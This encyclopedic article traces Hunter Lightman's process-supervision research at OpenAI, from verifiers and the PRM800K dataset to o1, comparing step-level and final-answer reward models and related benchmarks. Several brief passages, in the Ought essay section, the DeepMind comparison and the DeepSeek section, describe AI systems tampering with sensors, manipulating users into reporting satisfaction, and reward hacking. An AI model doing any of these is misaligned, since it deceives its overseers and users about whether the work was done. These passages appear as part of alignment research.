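# Hunter Lightman and OpenAI's process supervision research, from "Let's Verify Step by Step" to o1

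## Teaching language models mathematics before 2023

Hunter Lightman is an AI researcher who works on reasoning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at OpenAI. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways to train a model to judge mathematical solutions. Outcome supervision gives feedback based only on a solution's final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each intermediate step. OpenAI credits Lightman as a foundational contributor to o1, its first reasoning model, meaning a model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

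Before working on mathematical reasoning, Lightman was an engineer who built data infrastructure at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. Lightman joined OpenAI through its residency, which a speaker at an OpenAI forum event described as a route into research roles for people without a research or deep-learning background. About a year and a half later, in July 2023, Lightman was on a team called MathGen and gave the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*.

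In the talk's simple account, language models had trouble with mathematics because they learn the patterns of the text they train on. The internet has many lists of things to do in San Francisco, far fewer worked solutions to hard problems, and no solutions to unsolved ones. MathGen asked how to amplify the small part of that text that contains careful reasoning.

### Chains of thought, votes and reward models

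A short algebra problem can introduce the methods researchers had tried before 2023. A line parallel to y = 4x + 6 passes through (5, 10). Where does it cross the y-axis? Parallel lines have the same slope, so the new line is y = 4x + b. Substituting the point gives 10 = 20 + b, so b = −10.

A model can output "−10" straight away, or it can first write those intermediate lines, which are called a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write them by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gained nothing.

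Lightman offered two explanations for the gain from asking for steps: the model can spend more computation on the problem, and the request steers it towards the better-reasoned part of its training data. Wei and colleagues had tested the effect of extra computation by having models print a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before answering. Accuracy stayed near the baseline, so extra computation alone, at least in that crude form, does not account for the improvement.

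Another way to improve accuracy is to sample many solutions to the same problem and choose among them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting, under the name self-consistency, which keeps the most common final answer. Suppose five attempts at the line problem end in −10, −10, 30, 6 and −10. The 30 comes from a sign error, and the 6 from copying the original line's intercept. Correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different ones, so the vote returns −10, the correct answer.

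Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If the five answers are 30, 30, 6, 10 and −10, the vote returns 30 and discards the correct solution. A reward model, trained to score another model's outputs, could still pick it out. In best-of-N, a model called the generator writes N candidate solutions, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. How well this works depends on the quality of the scores, which in turn depends on the feedback used to train the reward model.

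In his talk, Lightman used the equation x² = 4 to show how feedback on final answers can go wrong. Suppose the answer key lists 2, one of the two roots, and a model misreads the square as a doubling, writes 2x = 4 and concludes that x = 2. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from final answers, so this solution enters its training data as correct. A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step, so 2x = 4 counts as an error. Researchers call a solution accepted despite wrong reasoning a false positive.

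### Verifiers for grade-school problems

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built an ORM, which they called a verifier. They reasoned that a generator writes from left to right with no mechanism for correcting itself, so one mistake usually ruins the rest of the solution. To study this, they released GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 word problems that each take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. Cobbe and Kosaraju later became primary authors of the 2023 paper alongside Lightman.

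They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems for only two passes, because longer training made its solutions less varied. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned from those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For each new problem, the fine-tuned model generated 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score. The verifier produced a score after every token, or word fragment, which worked better than a single score at the end, but the labels it was trained on were still based only on the final answer.

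With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain that Cobbe and colleagues equated with a thirtyfold increase in size. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the best system scored 55% on a set of test problems, while a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Written steps mattered here too, since the 6-billion-parameter generator's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when the team trained it to give the answer directly.

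Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400 and then declined. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, which a larger search was more likely to find. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which they took as a hint that verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics rather than thorough checking. They acknowledged false positives in the training labels but did not measure them.

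### The MATH dataset

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) went beyond grade-school arithmetic in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each problem has a final answer in a fixed format that a program can check. A 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model with extra mathematical training had the best score at release, 6.9%. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% when given a few examples in its prompt. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

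Asking models to write out steps before answering lowered their accuracy on the dataset. The researchers also estimated that if scores kept rising with model size at the rate they measured, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, so they concluded that progress would need new methods.

Fifteen months later, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues at Google (2022) introduced Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started with PaLM, a general language model that scored 8.8% on MATH, and trained it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Minerva scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with majority voting over 64 attempts. Models have since saturated the benchmark, according to a 2025 remark quoted on Willison's blog.

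With 256 attempts per problem, the 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva reached the right final answer at least once on 84.5% of problems, while majority voting got 43.4%. Some of those right answers came from flawed reasoning, but after discounting such false positives, Lewkowycz and colleagues still estimated that more than 68% of problems had at least one sound solution among the attempts. So the generator often wrote a correct solution that the vote discarded. A reward model that judged solutions better than voting could select more of these solutions without any improvement in the generator.

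Correct final answers were also weaker evidence of correct reasoning on MATH. On the grade-school problems, Wei and colleagues had read 50 solutions with correct answers and found two that reached them by coincidence. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked answers to 100 MATH questions by hand and estimated a false-positive rate of 8% overall and 30% at the hardest level, though the 30% is rough because each level had only 20 questions. The increase with difficulty is still a problem for an ORM, because its labels are least reliable on the problems where it has most to learn.

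### Ought's case for supervising process

The general argument for supervising steps came from outside mathematics. Stuhlmüller and Byun set it out in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought's essay on its own strategy, when the organisation was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They credited anything new in the essay primarily to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument begins with tasks whose outcomes can't practically be used for training. Training a model on the thirty-year effects of a policy, for example, is impractical because each data point would take thirty years to collect. But people trust some work before seeing the result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy because they understood its modules and the plan that joined them. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed building AI systems the same way, by breaking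 a long task into short ones that make sense on their own and having people demonstrate or judge each one.

The other half of the argument is about safety. An outcome measure is a proxy that cannot fully separate good results from results that only look good. For a sufficiently capable system trained on it, corrupting the measurement, for instance by tampering with sensors, will eventually be easier than doing the work. If people instead understand what each component does and why it should do it well, there may be no measurement to corrupt. Ought called this "safety by construction".

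Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system to raise one overall score, will almost always beat a hand-designed decomposition on that score, and that it erodes the separate meaning of the parts. Computer vision and language processing had both moved to end-to-end training. They hoped that a process-based system might reject changes that made it less understandable, but one reader replied that the people running it would have no reason to keep such a rule when dropping it improved results. Another argued that a model optimised for a known outcome may be easier to predict than thousands of lines of human-written code, in which case scarce human attention should go into specifying the outcome better.

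Ought also wants the parts of a system to be understandable, with as little opaque computation as possible, which requires more than labeling each line of a chain of thought. Step labels apply to the text a model writes, but most of the computation that produces the text happens inside the network. Evidence that step labels improve mathematical solutions therefore supports only part of Ought's case.

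### DeepMind's comparison

That November, DeepMind published the first comprehensive test on a language task. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained 70-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and reported two error rates. The first is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. The second is how often human annotators found at least one bad step in solutions that reached the correct final answer.

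The experiment used supervision both to train the generator and to choose among its solutions. The generator could learn by reinforcement from final answers alone, or by imitating complete human-written solutions, which the team treated as a form of process supervision. The system could then choose among 96 sampled solutions by majority vote, or with votes weighted by an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM).

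| Generator learned from | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The method that needs only a few tokens of human-supplied text per question has a final-answer error rate nearly as low as that of imitation, which needs hundreds. The rates are 23.5% against 22.3% with voting, and 16.6% against 14.8% with an ORM. The last column shows its drawback, which is that it more often reaches correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses six masks a day, then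 doubled the figure because there are "2 days in a day", and so arrived at the right total of 12 for two days.

The reasoning figures are noisy because annotators disagreed about errors. The 19.8% could be as low as 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, or as high as 31.7% if one was enough. The large gaps in the table are suggestive, but the gap between 4.4% for the ORM and 3.5% for the PRM means very little.

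The reward models nearly tied, apparently because the ORM had also learned to judge individual steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its step-by-step predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They guessed that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, so it learns to check steps even though nobody labelled them. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

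A simpler reason not to judge PRMs by the tie is that the team had few step labels, because people had to produce them. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, which yielded 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The ORM was trained on 96 automatically labelled solutions per training problem, while the PRM had so little data that the team initialized it with the ORM's parameters. The problems were also short and easy, so a correct final answer was already a fairly good sign of correct reasoning.

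DeepMind's result left open whether enough step-level feedback would also produce more correct answers on problems hard enough that a model could reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In their 2023 experiment, Lightman and colleagues changed DeepMind's conditions by using a stronger base model, the MATH problems, and PRM800K, a far larger set of human step labels.

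## The 2023 experiment and the PRM800K dataset

Lightman and colleagues compared only reward models. They kept the generator fixed and did not improve it with reinforcement learning, so each reward model selected from the same pool of solutions. They evaluated the reward models by best-of-N on test problems, using a program to check the final answers.

### Collecting the step labels

The generator began as the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token. The team fine-tuned it on MathMix, a collection of about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and had it attempt the MATH training problems. They kept the attempts that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned the model on those for one pass. This last stage taught the generator to write one step per line, so that people could label the steps separately. The team did not intend it to add mathematical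 skill.

Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and makes progress towards the solution, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two slightly different ways. In their main text, it covers ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In their account of the labelling instructions, it covers correct, easily checked steps that make no progress.

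One solution in the dataset is an attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step restates the goal and the second proposes factoring both numbers into primes. The labeller marked both neutral. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000, so the labeller marked it negative. The other 13 steps have no labels, because for most of the project labellers stopped at the first error.

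The team chose this rule to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. If a solution is entirely correct, both kinds of supervision show that every step is right. If it contains a mistake, both show that a mistake exists, and process supervision also shows where the first one is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. The rule also keeps the human work similar when there is no answer key, because a person then has to look for the first mistake to judge the whole solution. MATH has an answer key, so its outcome labels take almost no human work, but the two methods would require similar work in harder subjects that lack one.

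Labels on obvious mistakes would have done little to improve the PRM. The team mostly showed labellers what they called convincing wrong-answer solutions, which the current best PRM scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, unless the automatic grader had made an error. Choosing examples this way is a form of active learning.

The team collected the labels in two phases. In the first, which produced about 5% of the labels, people rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable but unproductive steps. The second phase had ten rounds. In each round, the team sampled complete solutions from the generator, ranked them with the PRM, sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to labellers, and retrained the PRM on all the labels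 collected so far. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase end correctly, compared with 85.1% from the first, but 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct because failed solutions often start well.

The full PRM800K release has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, Lightman and colleagues removed the quality-control labels and those from tasks that labellers could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

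Lightman recalled in his 2023 talk that finding people who could do the work took many attempts. The team eventually recruited mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted a job similar to a teaching assistant's, for slightly better pay. Before the second phase, each labeller had to complete 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. Each round then included 10 to 20 check questions among the ordinary ones, and the team removed labellers whose work slipped too far in quality.

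OpenAI showed the labellers each problem's correct final answer because it could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but did not show them a worked solution. It also used the answers to identify wrong solutions, and so to choose which solutions the labellers saw. Process supervision in this experiment therefore benefited from an answer key, which some fields lack. Human step labels are also hard to replace. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that one automatic labelling method deviates significantly from human annotation, however much sampling it uses.

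### Turning step scores into one score

The PRM reads a solution once and, at the end of each step, predicts the probability that the step is correct. Best-of-N needs a single number per solution, so Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct, which is the chance that step one is correct, times the chance that step two is correct given that step one is, and so on. Labeling steps only up to the first error suits this calculation, because the PRM learns to judge each step when the steps before it are acceptable.

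Multiplying the step scores slightly penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.97 each give about 0.74, while three steps at 0.92 give about 0.78, so the shorter solution ranks higher despite its lower step scores. Using the lowest step score instead would reverse the order, with 0.97 for the longer solution and 0.92 for the shorter one. A longer argument has more places to go wrong, but a solution can also be long because it spells out easy steps that another skips.

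The team tried scoring each solution by the product or the minimum of its step scores, with neutral steps counted as either positive or negative. The four combinations performed similarly, solving between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems. The team used the best one, the product with neutral steps counted as positive.

### Results with GPT-4

The conference version of "Let's Verify Step by Step" reports results on 500 held-out MATH problems, with 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. The PRM chose a correct answer on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM on 72.4%, and majority voting on 69.6%. The PRM led the ORM by 29 problems, but the size of the gap is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two percentage points from the choice of 500 problems. However, the PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased.

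The PRM also led at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples rose, as Cobbe and colleagues had seen with their verifier, but the PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same solutions. Lightman said the PRM was particularly good at catching arithmetic mistakes, so for a long trigonometry problem it could discard 99 solutions with a mistake and keep the one without. He thought this was why giving the model tools such as a calculator had not raised the score above 78%.

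These results do not isolate the effect of process supervision, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. It was about ten times larger than the PRM's and did not share its bias towards solutions with wrong answers. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have given it very few correct examples, and adding randomly sampled solutions to PRM800K did not improve it. The team therefore compared each model at its best, which helps identify the strongest system but does not show why one did better. They also could not repeat the experiment with other choices, because, Lightman explained, they could afford the labels for only one attempt at this scale.

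### Smaller models and a controlled comparison

To make a direct comparison, Lightman and colleagues replaced the human labellers with the large PRM. They used it to supervise small reward models, whose base model had about 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and trained three kinds of reward model on identical solutions:

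- A PRM learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first step it marked as wrong.
- An ORM learned from the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which counted as correct only if every step passed.
- Another ORM learned from a check of the final answer.

A step failed if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The team set this low threshold because the large PRM leaned slightly towards positive labels.

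The small PRM beat both ORMs at every amount of training data. The ORM trained on the large PRM's verdicts did noticeably better than the one trained on final answers, which suggests that the gap was partly due to false positives in the answer-based labels. Lightman and colleagues considered the verdict-trained ORM the more relevant baseline, because they thought MATH exaggerates the problem of false positives, but they left readers to decide. Readers who care about how outcome supervision works in practice may prefer the answer-based version, since it is the cheap method people would actually use.

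The comparison between the small PRM and the verdict-trained ORM is the most informative in the paper. Both learned from the same solutions and the same labeller, so neither false positives nor the choice of data can explain the gap. The difference is that the PRM also learned where each wrong solution first failed.

Lightman and colleagues explain the advantage through credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused its failure. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, an ORM receives one negative label and must infer the faulty step from many other examples. A PRM receives labels showing that the first six steps were sound and the seventh was not. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error, so another negative label for a whole solution adds very little information, while the location of the error is still useful. Lightman suggested that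 an ORM might match a PRM if it had much more data from which to infer where errors occur. If so, step labels teach the same skill more efficiently.

The team also used the small models to estimate how much active learning helped. They trained a selector PRM on one solution per problem, used it to score 1,000 more per problem, and built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the wrong ones it rated most convincing. They compared how quickly performance rose with and without this selection, and estimated that it made labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Lightman described the improvement in performance as "a little bit better, but not a lot better".

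That estimate covers a single round of selection, but the human data came from ten rounds with retraining in between. When the team retrained the selector repeatedly in the small-scale runs, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better. They still expected some form of repeated retraining to help but said they had no concrete evidence. So it is unclear whether ten rounds made PRM800K more valuable than one round would have.

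### Tests on new exams

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large models on recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. These exams came out after OpenAI had compiled GPT-4's pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
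|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the counts for the individual exams add up to 234. Weighting the PRM's scores by those counts reproduces its overall score of 72.9%, so 224 is probably an error.

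The PRM scored highest on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its step labels were all for mathematics. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the AMC questions, where the PRM led the ORM by only three or four questions. The samples are small, but they suggest that the PRM generalized to new material better than the ORM did.

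### Contamination and false positives

The exams also address the concern that GPT-4 had already seen the MATH test problems, many of which people discuss online. Lightman and colleagues removed matching text from MathMix but acknowledged that they could not rule out rephrased versions. They saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read. They also pointed to problems the generator rarely solved. For example, only 0.1% of its attempts to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100° succeeded, yet the PRM still found a correct one. A model that had memorised the solution would presumably succeed more often.

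"Let's Verify Step by Step" responds to the contamination concern mainly by arguing that contamination should affect all the methods similarly. This is persuasive for the ranking, because the PRM, the ORM and the majority vote all chose from the same solutions. It gives less reason to trust 78.2% as a measure of how well the system would do on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty.

The PRM makes mistakes. In one example, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours into Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The generator counted five outcomes out of 30 in which the bags end up the same, giving a probability of 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved, so there are ten such outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The PRM missed the error, which Lightman and colleagues called subtle because the count looks reasonable. Their other examples include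 a mishandled equation and a long division that drops leading zeros.

The test counts these errors as failures because they lead to wrong answers, but it counts a flawed solution as a success if it happens to reach the right answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling* (2025) identifies this as a general weakness of evaluations that compare only final answers. Unlike DeepMind's reasoning-error rates, the 78.2% figure is not based on humans checking the steps, so the share of fully sound solutions may be lower.

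### Reconciling the result with DeepMind's

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found almost no difference between a PRM and an ORM on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale runs, a PRM trained on a little data performed about as well as an ORM trained on a lot, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind had made. The PRM did better than the ORM as its training data grew. PRM800K's filtered set has about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind had. The small-scale runs also suggest that process supervision can help with models smaller than GPT-4.

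This explanation fits the data, but the team did not repeat the experiment on grade-school problems, so the difficulty of MATH could also have contributed. DeepMind's ORM learned to recognise bad steps from final answers alone, which is probably easier when solutions are short and most of them succeed. However, the PRM led even on the easier MATH problems, which is some evidence against difficulty as the main cause. Whatever the cause, process supervision produced better results on final answers, which outcome supervision trains for directly, and the paper calls this a negative alignment tax.

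### How the test set became MATH-500

MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As the project grew, the team was labelling many solutions to the same training problems. To reduce the risk of overfitting, they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set and kept 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. Anyone who trains on PRM800K therefore needs to test on those 500.

Other researchers adopted this subset under the name MATH-500. Its dataset card, reproduced on Awesome Papers' *MATH-500* page, traces it to the 2023 paper. OpenAI used MATH-500 to evaluate o1 and later models in *simple-evals*, its public evaluation library. o1 scored 96.4%, and the strongest version of o3 scored 98.1%.

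The benchmark is now saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models score near the ceiling and no longer differ by a statistically reliable amount. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.4%, Grok 4 96.2% and GPT-5 96.0%, a spread of two problems. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. On Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, GPT-5 at its high setting ranks first with 99.4%. GPT-5's two scores differ by more than the leading models' scores do on either list, so the testing setup now affects the score more than the choice among those models does.

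Agarwal and Jain (2026) found in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* that the leading developers had stopped reporting MATH-500 scores by August 2026. The paper lists a MATH-500 score of 98.6% for Sarvam-105B, an Indian model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Sarvam-105B scored only 11.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%.

Some models have also memorised the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, it reproduced none of the questions' endings. Even training with random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score, but on newly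 generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved its performance.

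## From step labels to o1

Near the end of his July 2023 talk, Lightman described a puzzle in the results. The team had trained GPT-4 to point out wrong steps, so it evidently had enough mathematical knowledge to recognise them, yet it still wrote them when generating solutions. Process supervision had so far improved only the choice among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues had called training the generator with reinforcement learning (RL) "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out of the 2023 paper.

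Labels were the other obstacle. The cost of human labels rises in proportion to their number, so Lightman was exploring model-generated labels. The 2023 experiment had shown that a large model can label data for small ones, but OpenAI needed large models to improve themselves, and Lightman called the evidence on that inconclusive. Base models often accepted obviously false mathematics when asked to judge it. Labels for proofs were even harder to get. Process supervision suits proofs because it needs no final answer to check, but few people can judge the steps of a proof at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

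### Lightman's part in o1

OpenAI's credits for o1 list Lightman among 21 foundational contributors, in alphabetical order. The list also includes Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, his co-authors on the 2023 paper. Seven people appear separately under "Leadership", including Jerry Tworek as overall lead. Another 2023 co-author, Bowen Baker, appears in the longer list of contributors and among the staff who tested the model for weaknesses. The credits show that Lightman had a substantial part in o1 but don't specify what he worked on.

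In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman said he had been less confident about the project at the start than his colleague Noam Brown. He had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI working on getting models to solve mathematics problems, and he and his colleagues had built several "bespoke systems" to do this. Then they trained a model with the o1 method and various fixes, and it scored higher on their mathematics tests than any of those systems.

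The new model's chains of thought also read differently. When it got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong, stepped back and looked for another path, which the team called backtracking. Lightman had doubted that a model trained to predict one token after another would ever do this. Brown recalled long discussions about how to produce this behaviour on purpose. It then appeared almost by itself when the team tried letting the model think for longer as a baseline.

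Lightman's story describes a general training method overtaking specialised ones, but he did not say which bespoke systems he meant, so it can't be read as a judgment on PRMs.

Lightman liked that people could read o1's chains of thought to see how it approached a problem. While preparing for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, the team found that o1 had solved one problem by a strange method. Lightman thought the model did not know the usual solution and had kept trying until something else worked, so he did not see the method as a sign of genius.

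He also said that academic researchers who join OpenAI may be surprised by how much of the work is engineering, because it is hard to run new algorithms on new systems at unprecedented scale. He called o1 "absolutely not better at everything". He said it was already better than him at competition mathematics but not at software engineering, where his own tasks took longer than the few minutes o1 spent thinking. He hoped that longer thinking would make it a useful assistant for mathematical research, and found it harder to predict progress on tasks it did badly.

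### Did OpenAI train o1 with a PRM?

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale RL that teaches the model to use its chain of thought. Accuracy rose with more RL and with more thinking time. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school contest, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o. On MATH it scored 94.8% with one attempt per problem, whereas the 2023 system needed a PRM and 1,860 attempts per problem to reach 78.2%.

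The announcement does not describe the reward, the rule that determines which outputs RL reinforces. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it scored final answers, individual steps or both.

Many people assumed that OpenAI had trained o1 with a PRM. Within weeks of o1's release, *OpenR* (2024) presented an open framework inspired by o1 and built around process supervision. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) hypothesized that o1's training rewarded each reasoning step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the assumption, but acknowledges that it is an inference from OpenAI's published PRM research and its general description of o1's training.

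The most concrete clue is OpenAI's use of a "learned scoring function" to choose among 1,000 attempts at each AIME problem, which raised o1's score to 93%. "Let's Verify Step by Step" also used best-of-N selection with a reward model in 2023, but OpenAI does not specify whether o1's scoring function judged steps or whole solutions. This selection also happens after training, so the result doesn't show what reward OpenAI used to train o1.

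o1's backtracking is a reason to doubt that OpenAI reused the design from "Let's Verify Step by Step" unchanged. The 2023 process reward model (PRM) multiplied its step scores, so one bad step gave a solution a low score even if the next step corrected it. Used as a reward in training, that score would have penalized solutions in which a model made a mistake, noticed it and recovered. OpenAI could have changed the design, for example by scoring steps on whether they help to repair earlier ones.

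OpenAI's later account of o3, o1's successor, also suggests that the company did not rely on hand-designed step rewards. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o3's strategies "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL". For problems whose solutions were hard to check, o3 often wrote a simple, slow program and compared its output with that of a faster one. "End-to-end" suggests a reward for the final result, but the paper does not define the reward either. The public evidence shows that the 2023 researchers kept working on the same problem in o1 and that OpenAI used a learned scorer in some tests, but it does not settle whether training used step rewards.

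The same paper compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI specialised for the 2024 IOI. For o1-ioi, the team sampled 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, grouped them by their outputs, and ranked them with generated tests and a learned scoring function. o1-ioi scored 213 points within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. An early version of o3 scored 395.64 under the same limit, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For o3, OpenAI simply submitted the 50 attempts, out of 1,024, on which the model had spent the most computation. The paper, published in February 2025, credits Lightman and Kosaraju, among others, with the sampling infrastructure. This is the latest known public credit for Lightman's work.

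### Step labels without human labellers

Researchers outside OpenAI soon found a cheaper way to label steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a model continue each partial solution eight times. They labelled the latest step good if at least one continuation reached the known final answer. This gave them labels for about 440,000 solutions, compared with 75,000 in PRM800K's training set.

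They also used their PRM to reward a generator after every step, which the 2023 paper had not done. On MATH, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%. RL with an ORM raised it to 31.3%, so the advantage of step rewards over outcome rewards was only 1.7 points.

These labels measure whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is sound. Wang and colleagues' method would label the false step in Lightman's x² = 4 example as good, because continuing from it leads to the expected answer. Because the method relies on the answer key instead of a human labeller, it accepts some of the false positives that human step labels exclude.

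### DeepSeek-R1 and the success of outcome rewards

Several of *Math-Shepherd*'s authors worked at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that later trained its own reasoning model without a PRM. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by RL directly from a base model, with no human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, or code that passed its tests, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The training algorithm then compared each solution with the others in its group:

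advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all 16 follow the format, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes each correct solution more likely as a whole, including any bad steps. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score from the answer check, so the model learns nothing from it.

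During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, it began to check its work and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The kind of backtracking that had convinced Lightman can therefore emerge from rewards on final answers, without step rewards. This removes an argument for the PRM theory, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI trained o1.

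Outcome rewards made R1-Zero's reasoning harder to read, because the model mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added some readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models (both ORMs and PRMs) on reasoning tasks. It had found that large-scale RL led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, and that retraining the reward model took substantial resources. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek abandoned an early attempt with PRMs partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Defining a step was easier for Lightman and colleagues because they worked on mathematics and trained their generator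 to write one step per line.

### Can final results replace step labels?

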